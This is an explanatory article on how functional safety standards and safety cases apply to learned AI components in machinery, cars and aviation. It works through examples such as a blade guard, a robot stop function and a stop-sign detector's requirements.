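# Safety standards for AI systems, and how they differ from safety cases

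## What safety standards and safety cases are, and why learned behaviour is hard for both

A safety standard is a published consensus document that sets requirements for how people design, build, check and run a hazardous system, written so that an assessor can check them one by one. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that one particular system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers have relied on both for decades in nuclear power, aviation, railways and chemical plants, where the systems consisted of hardware and of software written to a specification. Many newer products contain a learned component, such as a car's pedestrian detector, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written code. Standards and safety cases both have trouble with learned components because they rest on ideas much older than AI.

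### Hazard, risk and safety function

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the most general of these standards, the IEC 61508 series, which it first issued in 1998 and revised in 2010. The process, rail and car industries have their own versions. IEC (2004) explains the series with the example of a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover to clean the blade trips a switch that cuts power to the motor and applies a brake.

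The blade is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Here the severity ranges from a bruise to an amputated hand, and the probability depends partly on how often someone lifts the cover, which might be many times a day or less than once a month. Nobody can reduce a cutting machine's risk to zero, so engineers aim for a tolerable risk. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a joint report on functional safety by the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes this as the level of risk that people accept in a given context under the current state of the art. In this vocabulary, safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so it depends on a judgement about what to accept as well as on measurement.

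A safety function, such as stopping the blade when the cover rises, brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, in the face of one specific hazardous event. Functional safety is the part of the machine's overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly. A sensor that switches off an overheating motor contributes to functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor guards against the same hazard but is not part of functional safety, because it does not detect the overheating or respond to it.

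For the blade machine, a hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and a risk assessment determines how dependable it must be. IEC's resulting requirement is that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the system shall cut the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second, and that the function shall have safety integrity level 2.

### Random failures, systematic faults and integrity levels

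The brake can fail in two ways. The first is a random hardware failure, such as a spring snapping or a relay sticking. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of identical parts is steady enough to use in calculations. The second is a systematic failure, which has a deterministic link to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Suppose the designer sized the brake for a light blade, but the catalogue also offers a heavy one, which takes two seconds to stop. Every machine with the heavy blade leaves the factory with that fault, and fitting a spare part of the same design will not fix it. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. ISO/IEC notes that the focus of the discipline moved from random failures towards systematic ones as software took over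 safety functions.

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for random failures. A safety integrity level is a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. For functions that run continuously, or that are called on at least once a year on average, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The middle column below gives the ranges from *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text (Lundteigen, 2026), and the right-hand column converts them into years of continuous operation.

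| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

The level applies to a whole function rather than a single device, so level 2 for the blade machine covers the switch, circuit, motor and brake together. Many railway signalling functions meet level 4, but some industries exclude it because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate anything so reliable.

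These rates leave out much of what can go wrong, because a fault such as a misread specification has no failure rate to look up. The level therefore also governs how engineers work. For example, IEC 61508 "highly recommends" automated checks on the error-prone parts of a programming language at levels 3 and 4, but not at levels 1 and 2. A team that skips these checks at level 3 or 4 must explain why. The assumption is that more disciplined development leaves fewer systematic faults.

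### How a standard works

In ISO's drafting guide, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A requirement is binding and allows no deviation (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015), but it binds only those who want to claim conformity, which means fulfilling every applicable requirement of the standard. The IEC offers its publications as recommendations for international use, and they become compulsory only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

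Standards require each phase of development to produce work products, which may be documents, datasets, models or records, so that an assessor has something to inspect when a team claims conformity. Under IEC 61508, one of these is the safety requirements specification, which lists every safety function with its integrity level. Engineers must keep it up to date throughout the system's life. An assessor's checklist might include whether the team calculated the response time for each hazardous event, and the team would provide the calculation. The standard's first four parts are mandatory for anyone who claims conformity, while the other three contain examples and methods that a team may replace with suitable alternatives.

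Documents from ISO and the IEC also differ in standing, though their covers look alike. An International Standard contains requirements that national standards bodies have voted on. A Technical Specification can contain requirements too, but committees publish one when the technology is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible. ISO and the IEC publish a Publicly Available Specification to meet an urgent need, based on the consensus of a working group or an outside organisation. According to ISO, it lasts at most six years, after which ISO must turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it.

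A Technical Report gives information and sets no requirements. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an overview of IEC 61508 that reprints the blade example, is a Technical Report. So is the ISO/IEC document on AI, although Lundteigen, a specialist, mistakenly calls it a technical specification. Because a Technical Report has no requirements to meet, a buyer cannot check a supplier's claim to conform to one.

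### The safety case

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote it, the argument has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Three parts make up the whole. The claim is what the authors assert, the evidence consists of the facts they offer in support, and the argument explains why those facts are enough. An invented case for the blade machine might run to four lines:

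- Claim: the machine is acceptably safe for trained staff to clean.
- Argument: the turning blade is the only thing that could seriously injure the cleaner, and it stops before a hand can reach it.
- Evidence: in 500 test lifts of the cover, the blade stopped within one second every time.
- Evidence: the hazard analysis, which an outside engineer reviewed, lists no other source of serious injury.

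The second line assumes that a hand needs more than a second to get from the cover to the blade, which neither piece of evidence addresses. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer find this gap, which would be easy to miss in the test reports alone.

Real cases have many more layers. In one example from KAN, the German commission for occupational health and safety and standardization, a product is safe if its electrical hazard is under control, which depends on an undamaged power cable, which in turn depends on adequate insulation. Each premise becomes a claim that needs its own support, until the chain reaches a test result or some other document. The case also includes assumptions, such as that users have experience with the equipment. KAN uses the broader term "assurance case", which covers arguments about any property; a safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is safety.

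According to Feakins and colleagues, the safety case formally entered British regulation in 1965, with the nuclear industry. Process plants followed in the 1980s, with the safety reports that the government required after the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974. Offshore oil followed in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform had killed 167 people. These regimes were based on the idea that a regulator should set the goal and the operator, who knows the plant, should show how it meets that goal.

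### The V-model

Conformity and the safety case both get most of their evidence from the same orderly development process, which engineers draw as a V. They work down the left arm, turning safety requirements into more and more detailed descriptions, from the software's architecture to the design of each module. They write the code at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, testing in the reverse order, first single modules, then modules together, then the complete system, and finally the system in the place where it will be used.

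Lundteigen follows one requirement down the left arm, that the software shall shut down a reactor on high pressure. In the architecture, pressure readings enter through a safety input module, one named controller runs the shutdown logic, and an output module commands the valves. In the detailed design, the reading comes from sensor PT-101 on channel 5 of a particular input card, and the command goes to valve XV-101 on channel 2 of an output card. An inspector can start from any wire or line of logic and trace it back to the requirement that justifies it.

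The same is true of the blade machine. The bottom of the V is one or two lines of code that cut the motor and apply the brake if the gap reaches 5 mm. A reviewer can read the code and trace it up to the requirement and across to the test, in which someone lifts the cover by 5 mm and times how long the blade takes to stop. That test is part of verification, which checks that the system meets its specified requirements. Validation checks whether meeting those requirements in the whole system achieves the intended safety. If someone can reach the blade in half a second, before it has stopped, the machine fails validation even though it passed verification.

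For conventional systems, verifying that a system meets its requirements is more dependable than getting the requirements right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mostly on code review, static analysis and testing. They trace the accidents to wrong or missing requirements. In their account of the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor.

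### What training removes

For a car that has to brake for pedestrians, engineers can still do the work at the top of the V. They can analyse the hazard and write that the car shall stop before it hits a person. The difficulty comes one or two levels down, where somebody has to specify what the camera software should count as a person. It should count a cyclist pushing her bicycle, a child in a dinosaur costume and a man whose lower half is behind a parked van, but not the life-size model in a bus shelter advert. Nobody knows how to write that rule in terms of pixels, so developers use a neural network. They show it many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels.

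Any specification is therefore implicit in the training examples, as Lundteigen puts it. ISO/IEC lists the missing specification first among the problems for verification and validation. Examples are a poor substitute for a rule where safety matters, because training fits the network mainly to what is common in the data and can steer it away from rare but real cases. Cases missing from the data have no rule at all.

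Tracing also fails. A detector may hold millions of weights, and the same weights help to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and lampposts. Even with access to every weight, a reviewer cannot find the one that is there because of the requirement about partly hidden people. Engineers usually measure how thorough their tests are by the share of the code they run. With a typical network, a single image runs nearly all of the code, so the figure is close to 100 percent and gives almost no information about which pedestrians the network will miss.

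Suppose the car does not brake for the child in the costume, even though the camera worked, the chip computed every sum correctly and the program contains no bug. This is called a functional insufficiency, a limit of the specification or of performance that can cause harm although every part works as built. It also meets the literal definition of a systematic fault, since the same image will produce the same miss each time and only a change to the network will fix it, so ISO/IEC extends the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures. But those measures work by finding where the product departs from its specification, and here there is no detailed specification to compare the network against and no particular place in it to look for the fault.

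Safety engineers faced a similar problem when programmable controllers began to replace the electromechanical relays they had used for shutdown logic until the 1980s. Many objected that software was opaque, that its faults could lie hidden for years, and that people would change it too easily. IEC 61508 was in large part the answer. It made software acceptable through discipline in how people specify, write and review it, which requires a function they can specify and code they can read. Lundteigen takes the 2010 edition not to permit AI at all, and finds that learned components are hard to reconcile with properties the standard seeks in software, including a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The difficulty varies by task. Where a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs, a trained model can be transparent enough for engineers to demonstrate that it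 fits the existing requirements, but recognising people in a street involves no such relationship.

A safety case looks better placed, because the people writing it choose their own argument and no clause requires them to trace each weight. KAN recommends assurance cases when there is still little experience with a technology. But this freedom helps less than one might hope. Showing that an implementation meets its specification has, in Bloomfield and Rushby's words, been "largely based on an understanding of how the implementation works in every circumstance", and that understanding is seldom available for learned behaviour. The safety case has to use test statistics instead. For example, the evidence might be that the detector found 9,990 of 10,000 pedestrians in a set of test images. That supports the claim about the car only if the images resemble the streets where the car will drive,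 and if the ten misses have nothing in common, such as all being children.

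## Choosing the standards that apply

Before a team can claim conformity, it has to find out which standards cover its product. No single standard covers every product with a learned component, and in late 2026 some of the most relevant documents are still drafts. The team chooses first by sector and the harm the product could do, then mostly by the AI's role, because the same neural network can raise very hard safety questions in one role and almost none in another.

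### Sector, harm and role

Committees use IEC 61508 as the basis for sector standards, and engineers use it directly where their sector has none (IEC, 2010). A team should therefore look for its own sector's standard first and use IEC 61508 if there isn't one.

*AI at work* (2021) describes three layers of machinery standards. Type A standards contain basic principles for all machines, type B standards cover safety matters that many machines share, and type C standards deal with one kind of machine. IEC 62061, a type B standard for machine control systems, derives from IEC 61508, while IEC 61511 serves a similar purpose for process plants. A robot maker would use IEC 62061 alongside ISO 10218, the type C standard for industrial robots. In February 2026 alone, ISO (2026) registered proposals for standards on autonomous soil-working machinery and on AI that analyses dental X-rays, so a search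 done the year before may already be out of date.

The hazard analysis comes next, since it determines whether the AI needs a safety standard. A network that counts finished parts for invoicing is unlikely to hurt anyone, even if it miscounts. If the AI could contribute to an injury, the team also has to check that the standard covers that kind of injury. IEC 61508, for example, doesn't cover electric shocks from the safety equipment itself. Its draft third edition requires teams to consider malicious tampering in the hazard analysis, but leaves the protective measures to other standards, such as the IEC 62443 series on cybersecurity.

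Then the team works out what the AI is there to do. TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, covers three roles:

- AI carries out a safety function itself, as when a neural network decides that a person is too close and stops a robot.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, as when a speed limiter restrains a vehicle whose route comes from an AI.
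- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function, for example to write its code.

All three concern guards and protective devices. Good practice under IEC 61508 is to start with inherently safe design, then add guards and protective devices, and then provide information for users. TR 5469 offers no method for AI in the first or last of these steps, so it would give little help to a team using AI to design a robot arm too light and slow to injure anyone.

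The AI's role can also determine whether a product can conform to a standard. ISO/IEC notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI. Under such a standard, a team that wants to use AI in its product must keep it out of the safety function and put a conventional guard around it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 grades each use of AI on two scales. The usage level depends on how close the AI is to the safety function, and the technology class depends on how well existing standards can deal with the technology. The table paraphrases the levels from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), in which India adopted the report unchanged. The examples are invented.

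| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network stops a robot when someone comes near |
| A2 | Inside the system, but unable to make such decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in a safety brake |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | An AI writes the code that triggers the brake |
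| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | An AI helps engineers to prepare a passive warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An AI's choices change how often the brake has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so well that it has no effect on it | An AI counts parts on an isolated computer |

Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but the team can identify further requirements and methods to cover the rest. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

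A product may contain elements from more than one class. The C++ libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic are in class I because engineers can check them as they would any other software. The trained model is more likely to fall in class II or III, though it can also be in class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify its parameters.

How much extra work the team faces depends on both the component's class and its usage level. Class I components need only the existing standards at any usage level. At levels A1 to C, class II components need additional measures, and class III components have no known route. At level D, existing methods of risk reduction are enough for all three classes because the AI cannot affect the safety function. The scheme allows for an AI that keeps learning in use only at level D.

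A deep network that nobody knows how to verify has no accepted route at level C but a fairly easy one at level D, so developers have a strong reason to argue for D. They also have some room to do so, because TR 5469 presents the scheme only as an example and sets no requirements, leaving assessors with no rule for settling a dispute about the level.

### A robot, a route optimiser and a code generator

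The first example is the network that monitors a robot's work area through a camera and stops the arm when a person comes near. It makes the decision inside the safety function, so it belongs at level A1. Because it is a deep network, it is class II at best. To justify class II rather than III, the team has to specify the additional requirements, data checks and tests that will cover what IEC 62061 and IEC 61508 do not.

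The team could also give the network a smaller role. Suppose a conventional light barrier stops the arm whenever anything crosses a line on the floor, and the network only slows the arm a little earlier. The network then adds to safety that is already acceptable without it, a use that TR 5469 treats as level C. This arrangement reduces production, because the barrier will also stop the robot for a passing trolley. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI was similarly conservative. For safety-critical functions, it refers only to classic measures such as light barriers, according to *AI at work*.

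The route optimiser is harder to classify. Suppose an AI chooses a warehouse truck's routes while a conventional limiter restricts its speed. The optimiser runs on its own computer with no connection to the limiter, which suggests level D, but its routes still affect how often the limiter has to act. TR 5469 gives an AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system as an example of level C. If an update made the optimiser favour long downhill ramps, the limiter might have to act 40 times a day instead of four. If the limiter fails once in 100,000 activations, the average time between failures would drop from about 68 years to under seven. To argue for level D, the team would have to show that the limiter is reliable enough for the worst routes the optimiser could choose.

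Even then, the limiter deals only with excessive speed. If the optimiser sends the truck down an aisle where people are stocking shelves, the truck can injure them without exceeding the speed limit. The team has to classify the optimiser again for that hazard. The limiter doesn't justify choosing D in this case, though another safety function that prevents the collision could.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that helps operators see more clearly where hydrogen is spreading. Its designers assign it level D because a separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. A bad prediction therefore cannot disable the shutdown, but an operator who sees a reassuring prediction might wait before acting, and the shutdown system would then have to activate more often. If so, level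 C seems the better fit.

The code generator never runs in the product, but its mistakes may end up there. If it writes the control code for the truck's speed limiter, level B1 fits best, since the finished function acts automatically. The generator itself may well be class III, but it produces ordinary code, which engineers can read, trace to a requirement and test as they would a colleague's. The sensible approach is to rely on these checks and trust the generator as little as possible. This works only if the engineers review the code as thoroughly as the integrity level requires, which could take up much of the time they hoped to save.

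The sector's rules on tools also apply. IEC 61508 has requirements for support tools, including language translators and testing tools. These remain in the draft of the new software part that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment. A 2026 draft amendment to the railway software standard deals with AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* lists mostly supporting uses, such as organising requirements, deciding which tests to run first and drafting documentation.

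### Faults and insufficiencies in a car

Car makers have to combine several standards because each covers different causes of accidents. For example, a stop-sign detector uses a camera and a neural network to find stop signs so that the car can brake. It might miss a sign for any of the reasons below.

| Why the car misses the sign | Kind of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error changes one of the network's weights | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
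| A programmer's mistake swaps the red and blue parts of the image | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 |
| The network does not recognise a sign under a layer of snow | Functional insufficiency in performance | ISO 21448 |
| Nobody specified the hand-held signs that road crews use | Functional insufficiency in the specification | ISO 21448 |

ISO 26262, the automotive functional safety standard, deals with malfunctions. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes its process, in which engineers identify hazardous events, set a safety goal for each one and assign the goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A up to D. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits its level. For software, the standard rates development methods as highly recommended, recommended or neutral at each level.

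ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, under the heading "safety of the intended functionality". It applies where safety depends on sensors and algorithms to interpret the car's surroundings, so it is closely relevant to a stop-sign detector.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Its measures against malfunctions build on ISO 26262, and its measures against functional insufficiencies build on ISO 21448. Combining them in one document is useful because some causes are hard to classify as one or the other. For example, the people labelling training images might mark 300 no-entry signs as stop signs. This is a development mistake, much like a programming error, but it shows up as poor performance from a network with no faulty code. A team working from the two older standards might classify the problem either way,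 or overlook it.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some products that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. But a team cannot rely on it alone, because it leaves hazard analysis to the other vehicle standards. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so it would not settle how to handle the code generator.

Another limit of the ISO specification is that it does not set detailed requirements for achieving a low enough risk. The committee did not think this was possible, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The specification concentrates instead on helping each project build its own assurance argument, so a team that follows it still has to make a large part of the case for its own product.

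### The main documents in late 2026

The next table lists the documents that a team is most likely to need.

| Document | Sector | Date and status | Kind | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Any, especially those without their own standard | Second edition 2010; third edition in preparation | International Standard | Hazard analysis, an integrity level for each safety function, and development methods to match |
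| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Any | 2024 | Technical Report | No requirements; it describes risks, methods and the two scales above |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | Any | Drafts | Technical Specification | Requirements for AI in Part 1, for use alongside a functional safety standard |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | 2018; new edition in preparation | International Standard | Safety goals, integrity levels and control of malfunctions |
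| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | 2022 | International Standard | A search for functional insufficiencies, and measures to reduce their risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | December 2024; marked for revision | Publicly Available Specification | A safety process and an assurance argument for the AI |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving | 2025 | Technical Specification | Safe design, verification and validation of the whole driving system |
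| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Industry standard from EUROCAE and SAE | Development and assurance of machine learning in aeronautical systems |
| IEC 62304 | Medical software | 2006, amended 2015 | International Standard | Defined software processes, which are stricter where a failure could cause worse injury |
| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | 2019 | International Standard | Risk management that continues after the device is on sale |

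The medical standards are used together. A maker of software that looks for tumours in scans would use ISO 14971 to work out what happens to a patient if the software misses one, and IEC 62304 to organise development accordingly. Neither standard was written mainly for learned components.

The new edition of IEC 61508 will matter to almost every sector. IEC had the final text of the software part ready for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the whole edition. The draft scope of Part 1 adopts the technology classes from TR 5469. It includes class I algorithms, and class II algorithms if the team also meets the additional requirements in TS 22440. It does not mention class III algorithms.

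However, the draft does allow integrity levels for the hardware that runs algorithms of any class, including class III. Buyers will need to be careful, because a supplier could correctly advertise a computer as suitable for safety integrity level 3 even though the neural network running on it has no integrity level.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. The original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, argued that existing cross-sector standards do not cover AI comprehensively and that this makes AI hard for industries to adopt. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The committee-draft vote on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a project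 page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In October the hydrogen paper still described the specification as under development.

The third edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the specification that it needs for class II. In the meantime, teams can take ideas from the drafts, and a customer could name one in a contract, but the requirements may change before publication. Anyone claiming conformity should give the edition and date of each document.

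The car standards are changing too. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a new edition of one part of ISO 26262 as a working draft. In February 2026 ISO registered proposals for two parts of ISO/PAS 8800, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. A separate technical report will apply the specification to automotive use cases, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* gives June 2026 as the project's start date.

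*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, found that automotive standards on AI safety paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole life cycle. The paper was published in November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800, which has clauses on both subjects, so the criticism is now partly out of date.

EUROCAE, which develops standards for European aviation, still listed ED-324 as a draft in October 2026. It expects to publish the standard around December 2026 and the supporting information and use cases in June 2027. An aircraft manufacturer designing a learned component today can follow the draft's general direction but cannot yet conform to the finished standard.

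### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that sell AI often advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an International Standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit its own work and correct problems. An outside certification body then checks that the management system meets the standard. The certificate applies to the organisation, within the scope stated on it, and does not show that any particular product is safe.

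Suppose the robot maker sets an objective of detecting 95 percent of people who come near the arm. It documents the risks, puts a manager in charge, measures the result every month and reports it to the board. An auditor could find all of this in order even though the robot would miss one person in 20, which is far too many for a safety function. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a minimum detection rate, because the organisation sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. Auditors also work from samples, so they might never look at this robot's records.

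Like ISO/IEC 42001, IEC 61508 is largely about process, and following a good process does not guarantee a safe product under either standard. But IEC 61508 ties the process to a named safety function with a specific hazard, an integrity level and a test against its requirement. An assessor who finds that the robot stops too late can reject the claim of conformity for that robot. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor who found the same problem would ask whether the company has a procedure for dealing with such problems and whether it followed that procedure.

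The certification rules reflect this difference. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs bodies that certify management systems, bars companies from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging. Work on checking AI systems themselves is at a much earlier stage. In February 2026, ISO listed a proposal for a separate standard for assessing whether an AI system functions correctly.

A certificate can still help someone assess the robot. It gives some reason to trust that the company keeps proper records of which data it used to train each version of the network, and that somebody is responsible for acting on customer reports. The assessor would need to confirm both for this robot, and would still need separate evidence that the robot stops in time.

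## Turning hazards into measurable requirements for a learned component

Choosing ISO/PAS 8800 for a stop-sign detector does not give a car maker numbers that a trained network can pass or fail. The hazard analysis produces a requirement such as "the car shall stop at stop signs", and no set of test images can show directly whether a network meets it. Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the steps from that kind of requirement to measurable ones. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI, applies these steps to a stop-sign detector and derives two requirements for the network. The guide simplifies the process and shows one pass where there would normally be many, but it gives enough figures to check whether a network that met the final requirements would be as safe as the hazard analysis requires.

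### Where the vehicle-level target comes from

Clause 9 starts from safety requirements that other engineers have already set for the AI under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For functional insufficiencies, the starting point is an acceptance criterion, which *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) quotes as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". For an automated car, it is often a maximum rate, such as a set number of events per million kilometres.

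ISO 21448 offers several principles for choosing the number. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four:

- The maker reduces the risk until further measures are no longer reasonably practicable.
- The system adds very little to the risk of death that people already face from natural causes.
- The system is at least as safe as comparable systems already in use.
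- The system prevents more harm than it causes, which engineers call a positive risk balance.

An annex to ISO 21448 works through a case, also relevant to stop signs, in which a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. In the example, the automatic system must brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To set the limit, the team divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 500 billion kilometres and 250,000 collisions, the limit is one needless braking in 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of two would make it one in 4 million.

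The comparison is strict in one respect, because most needless braking does not end in a collision. But Betschinske and colleagues interpret it as a positive risk balance, which is generous because automatic braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision in the statistics.

Putze and colleagues found a more basic problem in ISO 21448. The standard defines risk and acceptance criteria in terms of harm to people, but in places applies them to hazardous behaviour, a term it never defines. For the stop-sign detector, a limit of "one per million miles" might mean one injury or one missed sign. If one missed sign in 1,000 leads to an injury, the two readings differ by a factor of 1,000, so the team has to write down which event it is counting.

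A team can also wrongly conclude that it needs no target at all. ISO 26262 assigns no integrity level to a hazard if its severity, exposure and controllability together make the risk low enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) describes a car that allows hands-free driving only on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers hands-free driving there. This hazard gets no integrity level under ISO 26262, partly because the driver is still responsible, but it needs further assessment under ISO 21448 because someone could be badly hurt and drivers could not always prevent it.

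### The steps in clause 9

The requirements from the vehicle level apply to the "AI system", which includes more than the network. ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?*, defines it as an "item or element that utilises one or more AI models". In Hawkins's example, the system includes software that prepares the camera images, a stage that draws a box around each object, and a stage that labels what is in the box. The preparation software can reject an image that is too dark or too noisy so that the car can go into a safe state, which is an easier way to meet some requirements than training a better network.

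The team then defines two input spaces. The semantic input space covers the world in which the car has to drive safely, including roads, weather and signs. The syntactic input space describes the data the AI receives, such as the size and resolution of the images. A foggy junction may be in both spaces, but a sunny junction filmed at a resolution the team didn't specify is only in the semantic one. Hawkins expects teams to add detail gradually, as they learn which features of the surroundings affect the output.

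Next come the AI safety requirements themselves. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving them from:

- the functional requirements and the safety requirements from the vehicle level
- the input space
- safety-related properties of the AI, such as robustness
- safety analyses of the AI system
- insufficiencies that come to light in operation.

Each requirement must trace to the reason it exists. That reason can be a vehicle-level safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. For example, a requirement to detect signs from 80 metres traces to the need to stop in time, and a requirement about low sun traces to glare.

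A trace shows where a requirement came from but not whether it is strict enough. Clause 9 therefore also requires a justification that the refined requirements will achieve the vehicle-level ones, or will prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies, and most of the difficulty is in producing this justification.

Finally, the team must tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle which requirements the AI does not fully meet, and which it meets in only part of the input space. Those engineers might add another sensor, or agree that the car will not drive in fog above a certain density. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, describes a similar exchange between the AI's developers and those of the surrounding system. The team must also set any requirements that later monitoring on the road will depend on. The work products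 are the input space definition, the AI safety requirements, and a list of known insufficiencies with the inputs they affect.

### Three requirements for the stop-sign detector

Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles but doesn't give the number. Suppose it is 0.001, or one missed sign per million miles. If the car passes 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss at most one sign in 200,000.

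The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the software has several chances to detect it. The team has to decide how many of those frames must contain a detection, and how far from the sign the car must be to stop comfortably. Hawkins derives the requirements below from these considerations.

| Requirement | What the AI must do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres | The car drives through the sign |
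| False detection | Where there is no stop sign on the path, report one in less than 1% of frames | The car brakes and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Location | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | The car obeys a sign meant for another road |

The 80-metre requirement is adequate only up to a certain speed. A car that reacts for one second and then brakes at a fairly comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 71 metres to stop from 40 mph, and about 147 metres from 60 mph. If the operational design domain includes faster roads, 80 metres is too short. The team has to record the assumed speed with the requirement, or someone may later reuse the detector on a road that is too fast for it.

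The false-detection row gives the sensible reading of Hawkins's awkwardly worded requirement that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". An engineer could also read this as forbidding only false detections made with more than 99 percent confidence, and so allowing any number at 98 percent. Two test teams could write different tests from the same requirement and both believe they were right.

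### From frames to signs

The detection requirement is measured per frame, but the hazard is missing a sign entirely. Suppose the car has ten useful frames in which to find each sign. Each network in the table below finds the sign in 95 percent of frames, but how often it misses a sign entirely depends almost entirely on whether the missed frames are concentrated on the same signs.

| How the misses occur | Signs missed in all ten frames | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
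|---|---|---|
| Each frame is independent of the others | About 1 in 10¹³ | 0.00000000002 |
| The network misses 1% of signs in every frame and about 4% of frames at random for the rest | About 1 in 100 | 2 |
| The network misses a sign either in all ten frames or in none | 1 in 20 | 10 |

The target was 0.001 per 1,000 miles. The car does millions of times better than that if misses are independent, but 10,000 times worse if they are fully correlated. Real misses will fall somewhere in between, but the middle row suggests that they don't have to be very correlated for the car to fall short of the target. A hedge that covers part of a sign in one frame still covers it a thirtieth of a second later. The changing distance and angle make successive frames somewhat different, as Hawkins points out, but they don't help with faded paint or heavy fog.

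Counting frames has another weakness. At 40 mph and 30 frames a second, the car collects about 134 frames over the last 80 metres. If it then waits for 90 seconds in a queue near the sign, it collects another 2,700. A network that missed the sign throughout the approach but found it in every frame of the wait would score 95.3 percent and pass, although the frames it missed were the only ones that mattered for stopping.

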